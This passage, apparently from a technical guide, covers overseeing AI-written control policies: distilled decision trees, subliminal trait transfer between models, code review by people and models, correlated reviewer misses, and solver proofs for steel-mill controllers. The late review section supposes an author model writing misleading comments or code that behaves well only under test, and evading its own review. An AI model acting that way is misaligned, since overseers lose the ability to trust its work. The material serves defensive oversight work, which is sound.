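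A tree can also be too large for a person to review node by node. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes, which scored 4,014 compared with the network's 4,189. A computer may still be able to prove properties of such a tree.

### What approval of the teacher says about the student

Testing a network, even for months, isn't enough to justify approving a tree distilled from it, because the tree can behave differently. In the VIPER study's toy version of Pong, the network and its 31-node tree both averaged the maximum score over 50 games. The Z3 solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The network didn't have this fault, though it may have had others that nobody found.

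The tree was at least easy to repair. Bastani and colleagues added one node at the top that chooses a safer action in the affected region, and used Z3 to prove that the repaired controller never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. Each proof took under five seconds. The new node changes the tree's behaviour only on the inputs it selects, whereas retraining a network to remove one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere.

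A student also inherits flaws that its teacher's reward didn't penalize. The cart-pole network got the maximum reward for keeping the pole up, but neither it nor the tree trained to imitate it was stable in the engineer's sense of settling at the target position. Getting a tree with provable stability required replacing the teacher with a controller from control theory that already had a stability guarantee.

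Agreement with the teacher network is a poor measure of whether a distilled student policy is fit to run. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, distilled a network for the moon-landing game into several simple policies. The decision tree agreed with the network in 78 per cent of states but earned only 45.6 per cent of the network's reward. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum for each action and picks the highest, agreed in 73 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent of the network's reward, partly because it chose different actions from the network.

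Perfect agreement between a tree and the network it copies can be equally uninformative. In Ms Pac-Man, one of the networks chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. Its tree was a single leaf that matched the network exactly, which showed only that the network had learned almost nothing.

#### Small errors that grow

A student's mistakes also change which states it reaches next. Suppose it copies the teacher correctly 99 per cent of the time in states the teacher visits, and a run lasts 200 steps. It would make at least one mistake in 87 per cent of runs. If it could recover from each mistake at once, it would be wrong on about 2 steps per run. If its first mistake took it to a state the teacher never visited, and it acted wrongly from then on, it would be wrong on 114 steps per run on average.

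VIPER reduces this problem by running the student and recording the action the teacher would take in each state the student reaches. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with their weighting, the student's total loss grows in proportion to the length of the run. The earlier guarantee for DAgger allowed it to grow with the square of the length when one mistake could forfeit all later reward. The VIPER proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm, not the practical approximation used to fit trees.

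Kohler and colleagues found that students trained only on states the teacher visited did worse than those trained with DAgger. Qian and colleagues used only the teacher's states, which may help explain why their linear policies crashed the lander so badly, although they also blame the attempt to represent four distinct actions with one continuous number. An overseer should therefore ask which policy was running when the developers collected the training data.

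Even with VIPER, some states may never appear in the training data. A tree still returns an action for them, because every input reaches some leaf. If a steel controller's training data contained only positive force readings, the mill's code of −100 for "no reading yet" would fall in the leaf for the lowest forces, and the tree would return an action that nobody, including the teacher, had chosen for that case. Listing the range of training data that reached each leaf is an easy way to find such gaps, and a runtime guard can detect inputs outside that range.

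#### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a language model can also pick up another model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them, where no reader would find them. For example, they prompted a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists the models in which researchers have produced the effect, including GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, and small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

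Cloud and colleagues saw the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, or from models with matching starting weights, but not when the base models differed. Their explanation is that a student with the same starting weights as the teacher becomes more like the teacher overall when it learns to imitate any of the teacher's outputs. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights, so how general the effect is remains in dispute.

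A decision tree has no starting weights to share, so this explanation doesn't apply to it, though a tree can still copy bad behaviour if the teacher chooses bad actions in the recorded states. The explanation could apply to a small network if developers start from a copy of the teacher's weights. Training the network from random weights instead is a sensible precaution, since no filter could recognise the trait in the data and remove it.

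### Programs found by search, and then by language models

Researchers also used neural networks as teachers to find programs. In programmatic reinforcement learning, the policy is a program in a chosen language instead of a set of network weights. Verma and colleagues trained a network to drive the racing car, then searched for a program whose actions were close to the network's.

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes how the search worked. The search generated candidate program structures by brute force and adjusted the numbers in each one until it imitated the network as closely as possible. It then picked the candidate that drove best and tried small changes to it, scoring each by a mixture of how closely it imitated the network and how well it drove. People still had to design the language,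 and they had to keep it small because the number of possible programs grows so quickly with length.

A language model can propose a sensible structure without a purpose-built language or a neural teacher, but it is less good at choosing numbers. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, let a model write the Python and then replaced every number in it with an adjustable parameter, usually fewer than 20 per program. A separate optimiser tried 100 changes and kept those that raised the score. Rewards increased on all five tasks, including from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum and from 33.8 to 152.5 for a simulated four-legged robot. The language model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might choose better numbers without the optimiser.

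Because of this division of labour, an overseer's approval record must include a program's fitted numbers as well as its structure. The search database of Bosio and colleagues identifies a program by its structure alone, which sensibly avoids storing near-duplicates but is not enough for an approval record.

A policy may also be only partly readable. For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues had a model write formulas for quantities such as body posture and the difference between limbs. A search then fitted a table of weights that turns these quantities into motor commands. A reviewer can understand each formula, but must analyse the weights like those of a one-layer network.

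Hand-built search remains competitive with coding agents when somebody has designed a good language for it. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) compared a coding agent with a systematic search through programs in a compact language on 14 games. The search, running on a laptop, beat the agent working alone. The best results came from letting the agent sketch the overall structure and having the search fill in the gaps. An overseer can therefore use a restricted language, which makes proofs easier, without necessarily making the policy worse.

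### Whether programs cope better with new conditions

Advocates of programmatic policies have long claimed that programs generalise better than networks, meaning that they keep working in conditions that differ from training. Verma and colleagues reported this for the racing car, where their programs completed unfamiliar tracks on which all the networks crashed.

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly. On one training track, the program took 2 minutes 38 seconds per lap and the network 1 minute 49. They then trained new networks with a reward that put less value on speed. Of the 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to complete it. Of those 13, 76 per cent also completed one unfamiliar track and 69 per cent the other. Of the 15 trained on the harder track, four learned to complete it, and all four also completed both of its test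 tracks. This method needs many attempts, because most of the networks never learned to complete their training track.

Rajabpour and colleagues found a similar explanation for Karel, a set of puzzles in which a robot moves around a grid. The programs could sense only the neighbouring cells, while one of the networks in the original comparison took the entire grid as input and failed when the grid grew from at most 12 by 12 cells to 100 by 100. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited input as the programs, plus its own last action. This network solved four of the five puzzles perfectly on the large grid, while the original programs had solved only two. Both the network and the programs failed almost completely on the fifth.

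In a parking task, the programs' success rate fell from 26 to 16 per cent when the gap between the parked cars became narrower, and the networks' fell from 86 to 18. The programs' rate fell less, but the networks still parked slightly more often. Two of the 30 programs solved every test case and none of the 15 networks did, which matters more than the success rates to an owner who will deploy only the best policy.

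The disagreement is partly about what counts as an advantage of the form. A small language restricts the inputs a policy can use, and a weaker search leaves the policy less finely tuned to the training conditions. Both seem to help a policy cope with change, and an engineer can build both into a network. But the engineer has to know which inputs to remove, while a small language restricts them automatically.

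Code has a clearer advantage when the task needs an algorithm with memory. Rajabpour and colleagues tested this on a mostly empty maze, where following a wall doesn't work. A language model wrote a breadth-first search, which explores all the nearest cells before moving outwards. The search solved mazes of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells every time, while networks with memory averaged about 0.1 out of 1 on both sizes. However, the program search was run only once, and the resulting program relies on jumping between distant cells, which a robot on the ground couldn't do.

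More recent work with language models hasn't settled the matter. Ahmed and colleagues' Flappy Bird controllers survived several changes in physics, but they didn't test a neural policy under the same changes. The best steel controller was also ordinary code, and it stalled under unfamiliar conditions. An owner who is told that a policy will generalise because it is a program should ask for the same tests as for a network.

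### Whether people understand the result

Claims about readability have even less evidence behind them. Guo and colleagues say that engineers can inspect and verify their 59-line landing program, which earned a lower average reward than the network (144 against 214). They measured its length but didn't run a formal check or ask anyone to explain it. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns programs made of if-else rules, acknowledges that someone still needs to verify whether such programs are easier to understand.

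Kohler and colleagues cite older user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. Those studies tested classification models, which make one judgement at a time. A policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input, so a reader may understand every branch of the tree and still not foresee, for example, that the policy will swing a paddle back and forth.

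Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants a decision tree policy for Ms Pac-Man and four game states, and asked which action the tree would give. The published questions don't fit the published tree. The tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. A participant with that tree and those numbers couldn't get past the first branch.

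A deeper problem with the study is that the tree's inputs are 16 features that a neural network computes from the screen image, and nobody knows what they mean. A language model's explanation of one decision was that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and two others were below theirs. This is accurate, but a player can't learn anything from it about ghosts or walls. A tree is only as readable as its inputs, so the moon-landing tree, which uses speeds and angles, is much more useful to a reviewer.

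The printed trees show only three levels, but the scores belong to the full trees. A simplified drawing is a reasonable way to introduce a policy, but an overseer who approves it has approved a different policy from the one that will run. If the simplified tree is good enough, the owner can deploy it instead, though it would need its own tests and proofs. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) found that removing branches does not reduce immediate reward up to a point, after which performance declines.

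People's ability to edit a policy is a better sign that they understand it than their ratings of how much they trust it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes tree programs that people can explain and change, much as Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree. An owner could test the intended reviewers' understanding by planting a fault in the complete policy and asking them to predict its actions on unusual inputs, find the fault and fix it without breaking anything else.

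## Reading the code: review by people and by models

Even if a policy is easy to read, somebody still has to read it before it runs. In ordinary code review, an engineer usually reads a colleague's proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the main program. The reviewer looks for mistakes and checks whether other engineers will be able to maintain the code. A policy is usually much shorter, and its owner is more likely to replace it than maintain it, so tidy style matters less. The reviewer mainly needs to know which action the policy will take for every input it could receive, including unexpected ones.

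### A procedure for reading a policy

Suppose an owner wants a trading rule that holds a share while its average price over the past 20 days is above its average over the past 50, and otherwise holds cash. The rule should also sell if the price falls 5 per cent or more below the purchase price, which the program calls `entry`. An author model returns this function:

```
def decide(price, avg20, avg50, entry):
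    if price < entry * 0.95:
        return "cash"
    if price > entry * 1.30:
        return "cash"
    if avg20 > avg50:
        return "share"
    if avg20 < avg50:
        return "cash"
```

A reviewer could go through it in five steps.

1. Trace every branch to a requirement, and every requirement to a branch. The second branch sells after a gain of 30 per cent, which nobody asked for. The owner has to approve it or remove it.
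2. Look for inputs that no branch handles. If the two averages are equal, the function can return nothing at all. The same can happen in the first 49 days of trading, when there is no 50-day average yet. Python's data libraries usually mark a missing number with a special value, and every comparison with that value is false. The reviewer has to find out what the trading server does when it gets no answer.
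3. Check units and constants. The 0.95 matches the request. But London share prices usually arrive in pence, and the server may record purchase prices in pounds. A share bought for £5 would then have a price of 500 and an entry of 5, and the second branch would sell it at once.
4. Look for stored state and outside calls. This function stores nothing, but `entry` comes from somewhere else. If the server clears it after a sale, the rule may buy the share back the next day. If the server keeps the old value, the rule stays in cash until the price recovers, which could take years. A call to a clock, a file or a website would be another input to trace.
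5. Work out what should happen at each boundary, then run the program to see. For a share bought at 100, the owner wants to sell at exactly 95, but the first branch sells only below 95. Running the case is safer than doing it by hand, because computers round decimal fractions.

None of these steps reveals what may be the rule's worst fault, which is that a share split could trigger a sale. When a company splits its shares two for one, each holder ends up with twice as many shares and the price halves. The owner has lost nothing, but unless the server adjusts `entry` for the split, the rule registers a 50 per cent fall and sells. Only a reviewer who knows about share splits would think to ask whether the server does this.

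A list like this may add little once reviewers know what kind of fault to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants review code that contained vulnerabilities. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find one. Adding a checklist didn't significantly improve the result further, even when it was tailored to the faults in the code. An owner should therefore tell the reviewer which failures would do the most harm, and treat the five steps as an aid to memory.

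### How often people find faults

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the checks that participants had to run. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

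In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but a targeted check produced evidence that could reveal the fault in only 35. One program was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't show this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have shown it, because the total should be zero. In five tasks, the participant had the revealing output on the screen and didn't recognise it. A reviewer should therefore choose test cases with an obvious right answer and write the answer down before running the program.

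The success rate varied widely with the fault, from 8 per cent for the hardest task to 75 per cent for the easiest, so the overall 39 per cent wouldn't apply to other programs. The rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen which of their earlier solutions were wrong. They checked about as often in the second round as in the first, but chose their checks better.

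Reviewers also need to know the subject the code deals with. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 study of OpenAI's CriticGPT, models caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically spent 50 minutes on a task. Some reviewers knew Python but lacked the domain knowledge the task needed.

If a person and a model both review a policy, the person should read it first. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who started from an automated review kept the issues it listed but found hardly any others.

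### How much automated reviewers catch

OpenAI has a model review every pull request written inside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model commented on 36 per cent of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of those comments, 46 per cent led the author to change the code, compared with 53 per cent of comments on human-written changes.

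These percentages describe comments, so they can't show how many faults the reviewer missed. They also vary widely between studies. At the firm in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers marked 73.8 per cent of automated comments as resolved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that open-source projects adopted 16.6 per cent of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5 per cent of those that people suggested.

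Recall, the share of real faults that a reviewer finds, is more useful to an overseer. Trębacz and colleagues measured it on known issues in OpenAI's code while reducing how much the reviewer could reason. Even with little reasoning, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious issues, but recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. An earlier review model had found these issues and people had confirmed them, so the test excluded any faults that model had missed.

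OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision, the share of comments that are correct, because engineers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to be worth the trouble it causes:

value = *P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 10 per cent chance of being correct, takes half an hour to check, and does an hour's worth of damage to trust if it's wrong. If the fault would cause 10 hours of work later, the comment's expected value is 1 − 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 hours, and the reviewer should leave it out. If the same fault would do damage equivalent to 200 hours of work at a steel mill, the expected value is 20 − 0.5 − 0.9 = 18.6 hours. The owner of a policy that can do serious damage should therefore ask for more comments and accept more false alarms. OpenAI's reviewer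 allows this, since its instructions can range from reporting only the most certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

Automated review has improved quickly since then. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested models on 1,000 open-source pull requests that each contained a known bug. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7 per cent of the bugs within its first five comments. By July, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9 per cent, at about $3 per review. Performance dropped by up to 25.5 per cent on two large private codebases, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project to find.

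The models opened the faulty file in 95.6 per cent of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2 per cent. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8 per cent of their steps. A policy is small enough to run thousands of times during a review, so its owner should instruct the reviewing model to do that.

*PROBE* (2026) set a harder task, in which agents searched whole codebases for bugs without being directed to a particular change. The best agent found 20.8 per cent of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. Most of the agents' other findings were also real bugs, but they were more often local faults, such as a wrong comparison, whereas the maintainers' fixes more often concerned incomplete handling of inputs. A model may therefore be better at checking a policy's arithmetic than at noticing inputs the policy fails to cover.

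### Conventions that the code doesn't mention

Zietsman (2026) examined code review in which the reviewer has no specification to compare the code with. Each of three small experiments used five Python functions with one planted bug per function, and every model reviewed each function five times.

The first set had textbook bugs, such as a leap-year rule that mishandles centuries. Claude found all five every time.

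The second set of bugs broke conventions from particular fields. At first, comments in the code stated those conventions, so Claude only had to compare the code with the comments. After Zietsman made the comments neutral, Claude still found three of the bugs in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs. It never found the fifth, a function that interpolated interest rates linearly where the bond market uses a log-linear method. All five reviews raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the function correct.

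For the third set, Zietsman used four review tools and five more obscure conventions. The table shows how many of the five runs found each bug.

| Convention broken | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel that aircraft must carry | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which diagnosis code may come first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How to check a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
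| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function had swapped the reserves, which should be 30 minutes for jets and 45 minutes for piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule. All four tools missed the medical rule that a code for an external cause, such as a fall, can't be the main diagnosis.

Automated examples of correct behaviour caught every bug in all three experiments, but Zietsman had aimed them at the planted bugs, which gave them an unfair advantage. The samples are also tiny, because five runs on the same bug are not five independent observations. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), one review method found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24, but the runs covered only eight cases. Treating the runs as independent gave a p-value of 0.017, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance,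 but allowing for the repeats raised it to 0.0625.

The percentages therefore won't carry over to other policies, but the missed rules are still a useful warning. An owner can reduce such misses by giving the reviewer a written list of the field's conventions. Conventions that exist only inside one company are the most important to include, because no model could have learned them in training.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

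Claude and Codex come from different companies, but they missed the same two bugs in Zietsman's third experiment, so an owner who used both would have caught no more bugs than with either one alone.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30 of every 100 faults. If their misses were unrelated, the second reviewer would miss 30 per cent of the 30 faults that got past the first, leaving 9. Now suppose 25 of the 100 faults break a convention that neither reviewer knows. Each misses all 25, plus 5 of the other 75. If only those last misses are unrelated, both reviewers miss

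25 + 75 × (5/75)² ≈ 25.3 faults.

The second reviewer has caught fewer than 5 of the 30 faults that the first one missed, instead of 21. More generally, if each reviewer misses a share *p* of the faults and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss a share of

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

This equals *p*² if the misses are unrelated and *p* if they are identical. In the example, *ρ* is about 0.78.

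Yang and colleagues found that extra models can add little to a review. GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 57.3 per cent of the bugs in its first five comments. Combining three separate reviews by the same model raised this to 60.8 per cent, and combining reviews by three different models gave 59.8 per cent. If three reviewers of about that accuracy missed bugs independently, together they would find about 92 per cent. Some of the gap may come from the step that merges the reviews, which can drop correct findings. When asked for a more comprehensive review, GPT-5.6 Sol found 62.7 per cent, more than either combination, and cost far less.

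Models also make similar mistakes when they write programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had agents write a missile-defence program from the same specification, then used a million random inputs to test the 48 versions that had passed an initial test. At least two versions failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were unrelated. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared twelve models on 224 problems and found that different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict.

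Models' errors may overlap more as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In practice, when an AI reviews AI-written code, it is usually the same product that wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 AI-written pull requests that an AI had reviewed, and in 208,145 of them the same product wrote and reviewed the code.

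A person makes a better second reviewer than another model does. Yang and colleagues built their test set so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs and missed the other half. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2 per cent of the bugs that people had missed, so together they would miss 17.9 per cent of the full set. If the model's misses were unrelated to the people's, that figure would be about 14 per cent. The gap is much smaller than it was for the combined models. But the test set contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it can't reveal faults that people and models both overlook.

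An owner can also have several models write the policy separately from the same request, then compare what the versions do in borderline cases. Where the versions disagree, the request probably needs clarifying. Agreement is weaker evidence that the request is clear, since the models may all have misread it in the same way.

### What happens when there is too much to read

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 47 per cent said that they had to review changes that were too large at least half the time, and about a third said that they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least that often. Some 47 per cent said that reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common since AI-assisted coding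 began, while 19 per cent said it had become less common. For subtly incorrect code, 40 per cent said it had become more common and 26 per cent said less common.

Most respondents thought that AI had made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it had at least as much trouble keeping up with the volume as those who didn't, perhaps because the people with the most to review were the most likely to use it. These are opinions from one company, and only 9 per cent of the developers invited gave usable answers.

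Developers also said that authors had become less able to explain their own changes. The model that writes a policy is gone by the time anyone wonders why it chose 1.30, so the owner should keep the original request and have the model give a reason for each constant when it writes the program. A reviewer still has to check those reasons, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for a bad number.

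AI reviewers have taken on much of the extra work. They now do more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 conversations and found that about 86 per cent of those an AI reviewer started ended without a reply from anyone.

It is harder to tell whether people are reading less of the code that AI writes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the AI-written changes merged on GitHub in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, this had fallen to about 14 per cent, the same as for human-written changes. But the only reviewer was often the developer who had asked the AI for the code. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones; if not,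 they get less.

The problem is easier to manage for policies, because an owner usually deploys only a few of the programs a search produces. A reviewer could carefully read the two or three trading programs an owner is considering, though not all 35,190 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

### Missing requirements and misleading code

The main reason to keep a person reading the code is that a reader can notice a requirement nobody wrote down, which a formal check or a runtime guard can't. A simulation may also reveal one, but a simulator without share splits would never show the fault in the trading rule. A reader who sees `entry` might think of splits.

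People seem more inclined than models to ask such questions. Zhong and colleagues found that people asked about context or intent in 31 per cent of their opening comments on human-written code and 17 per cent of those on AI-written code. AI reviewers pointed out defects or suggested improvements in more than 95 per cent of their comments. An owner can ask a model to list a policy's assumptions instead of its bugs, but the medical example shows that the model may not identify which assumptions are wrong.

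Reading code is a much less reliable check when the code is meant to mislead. Even honest mistakes in comments can fool a reviewer. In one example from Yang and colleagues, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the change's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. An author model that wanted a bad policy approved could write such comments on purpose, or write a program that behaves well only when it appears to be under test.

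A reviewer can make this harder. One review can use a copy of the program with no comments and with neutral variable names, along with requirements from the owner, not the author model. The reviewer should question any branch that could tell a test from real operation, such as one that checks the date or an account number. Because a policy is short, the owner can also reject any line that nobody can explain.

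The detection rates in these studies would not apply to an author that deliberately chose faults its reviewers tend to miss. If the author and the reviewer are the same model, they are likely to miss the same faults. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that OpenAI's model is learning to evade its own review, but say there is no clean way to measure this directly. So far, their reviewer has remained about as effective on AI-written code as on human-written code.

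An owner who distrusts the model that wrote a policy should therefore rely less on reading the code and more on limiting what the policy can do. A program without access to the clock can't wait for a particular date to misbehave. If a proof shows that the controller never rolls a slab too thin, misleading comments in the code can't invalidate the proof.

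## Proving properties of the policy

A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs that no reviewer thought to try. For a short controller, a program called a solver can often find such a proof in under a second. A solver takes a list of conditions on unknown numbers and searches for values that satisfy them all.

### How a solver proves something about a program

This five-line controller resembles the simple hand-written one in the steel study. It sets how many millimetres the mill takes off a slab in the next pass.

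```
def reduction(thickness, target, limit):
    remaining = thickness - target
    if remaining <= limit:
        return remaining
    return 0.8 * limit
```

If the mill can remove everything that remains in one pass, the controller does that. Otherwise it removes 80 per cent of the mill's limit. The owner wants a proof that the controller never removes more than remains.

1. Translate the program into equations. Here, *remaining* equals thickness minus target. The result equals *remaining* if that is at most the limit, and 0.8 × limit otherwise.
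2. Add the range of inputs, for example a target of 5 to 15 millimetres, a thickness between the target and 110, and a limit of 20 to 50.
3. Add the opposite of the requirement, which is that the result is greater than *remaining*.
4. Have the solver look for numbers that satisfy all of these conditions.

In the first branch, the result equals *remaining*, so it can't be greater. In the second, *remaining* is greater than the limit, so 0.8 × limit can't be greater than *remaining* if the limit is positive. The conditions therefore have no solution, so no input in the range breaks the requirement. Solvers report this as "unsat", short for unsatisfiable.

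If the author model had written `if remaining <= 0.5 * limit` instead, the solver would find a solution, such as a thickness of 22, a target of 10 and a limit of 20. Twelve millimetres remain, which is more than half the limit, so the program takes off 16 and leaves the slab 4 millimetres too thin. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the program, and the author model can use it to repair the code.

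A solver may run out of time or reach an expression it can't handle, and neither outcome is evidence about whether the program meets the requirement. Solvers usually calculate with exact numbers, whereas Python rounds, so an owner should add a small margin to any requirement that holds only narrowly.

### An audit of 174 steel controllers

Siboni and colleagues used this method on a large pool of controllers that a model had written. In each iteration, Gemini 2.5 Pro described three strategies in words, picked one and wrote it as a Python function. The system then ran the function on eight simulated jobs and returned the scores for each component. They ran 52 searches with 730 iterations in total. Half the searches found their best controller by the fourth iteration. Only one search found the best controller overall, which scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for the hand-written controller.

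Searches of 10 to 20 iterations made the best use of a fixed budget. Since nobody knows the right length in advance for a new problem, Siboni and colleagues also tried a standard restart schedule, which mixes many short searches with a few long ones. It reached a score of 51.6 in 160 iterations. The audit covered the 156 controllers from this schedule and 18 from the search that had found the best one. It had five layers:

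1. Twenty-nine checks on the program's text look for forbidden imports, unguarded divisions, missing return values and similar faults.
2. Interval analysis works out the range of each output from the ranges of the inputs. It treats the inputs as unrelated, so a thickness of 5 to 110 and a target of 5 to 15 give a remaining thickness of −10 to 105, although a slab never starts out thinner than its target. Partly for this reason, it couldn't confirm that the reduction stays within bounds for 55 per cent of the controllers.
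3. A catalogue lists the eleven requirements on the controller's commands.
4. The solver Z3 tries to prove those requirements that suit it.
5. The audit runs each controller on 207 inputs, seven of them chosen by hand, to test whatever Z3 couldn't prove.

The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller and at most 0.24, so it could also run during the search and reject bad candidates immediately. The table gives the results for seven of the eleven requirements.

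| Requirement | Proved | Counterexample found | Left to testing | Failed in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction never exceeds what remains | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduction never exceeds the mill's limit | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduction is never negative | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Smaller grains never shorten the wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
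| A higher force never raises the speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| The speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |

The perfect scores in the first three rows are largely due to the simulator. Before each pass, it gives the controller a mask of 501 entries marking which reductions from 0 to 50 millimetres are currently allowed. The largest allowed reduction is the smallest of the mill's limit, 70 per cent of the slab's thickness and the thickness still to be removed, rounded down to a tenth of a millimetre. Every smaller reduction is allowed too, so Z3 can replace the mask with one number. Z3 then shows that any reduction the mask allows meets all three requirements, which is almost true by definition.

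In all 174 controllers, Z3's translator couldn't handle the code that picks a reduction from the mask. The evidence that the controllers pick an allowed reduction comes from the tests, and the simulator also enforces the mask before every pass. An owner who deploys one of these controllers should also deploy the component that enforces the mask, because the three proofs would no longer protect the slab without it.

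All 174 controllers needed testing for the thickness rule because of the same gap in the translator. An owner could avoid the gap by requiring the author model to compute the reduction with ordinary arithmetic, as the five-line controller does, and to leave the mask to a separate component.

### A controller that is safe but never finishes

The best controller passed the audit without an error, then got stuck while rolling a 100-millimetre slab down to 2 millimetres.

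1. The slab reaches a thickness of 5.400015 millimetres, so 3.400015 remain. The mask works in tenths, so the largest allowed reduction is 3.4.
2. The controller has a finishing branch that removes everything left, but only if the remaining thickness is no more than the largest allowed reduction. It misses this condition by 0.000015 millimetres.
3. The program falls through to a branch for slabs whose grains are already fine enough. This branch takes off about 9.5 per cent of the thickness, which comes to 0.5 millimetres.
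4. The simulated mill ignores any pass of less than 1 millimetre. The slab stays the same, so the controller gives the same command again, until the job runs out of passes.

Under the study's definition of the mask, the finishing branch can run only when the remaining thickness is an exact number of tenths. This is often harmless, because on slabs thicker than about 10 millimetres the fallback still removes at least 1 millimetre and the job continues. On thin slabs with fine grains, the fallback does not keep the job moving.

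The 2-millimetre job was outside the range of targets the proofs covered, 5 to 15 millimetres, but the fault also exists within that range. At 7.05 millimetres with a target of 5, the controller commands a pass of 0.7 millimetres, which the mill would not carry out either. This is consistent with the three safety proofs, because a pass that has no effect can't overshoot.

Siboni and colleagues give a one-line requirement that would have caught the stall:

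if *remaining* ≥ 1 and *largest allowed reduction* ≥ 1, then *reduction* ≥ 1

They expect Z3 to check it with the same treatment of the mask. That won't be enough by itself, since the mask allows a reduction of 0.5 millimetres. The solver also has to follow the code that chooses the reduction, and the translator couldn't do that for any of these controllers. The proof is easy for the five-line controller because it returns either everything that remains or at least 16 millimetres.

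The requirement also allows a controller to stop half a millimetre short of the target, and no pass of 1 millimetre or more could then finish the job without overshooting. A second requirement could forbid leaving less than 1 millimetre unless nothing is left.

Siboni and colleagues tested the controllers on 42 jobs outside the conditions of the search, including the 2-millimetre job, with changes such as thicker slabs, thinner targets and weaker mills. The best controller failed to finish five of them, and the hand-written one failed to finish two. On the six jobs with thin targets, the best controller averaged −17.2 and the hand-written one 33.1. Over all 42 jobs, the best controller still had the higher average score, 41.8 against 37.2, so an owner who looked only at that average would have chosen the controller that fails to finish more often.

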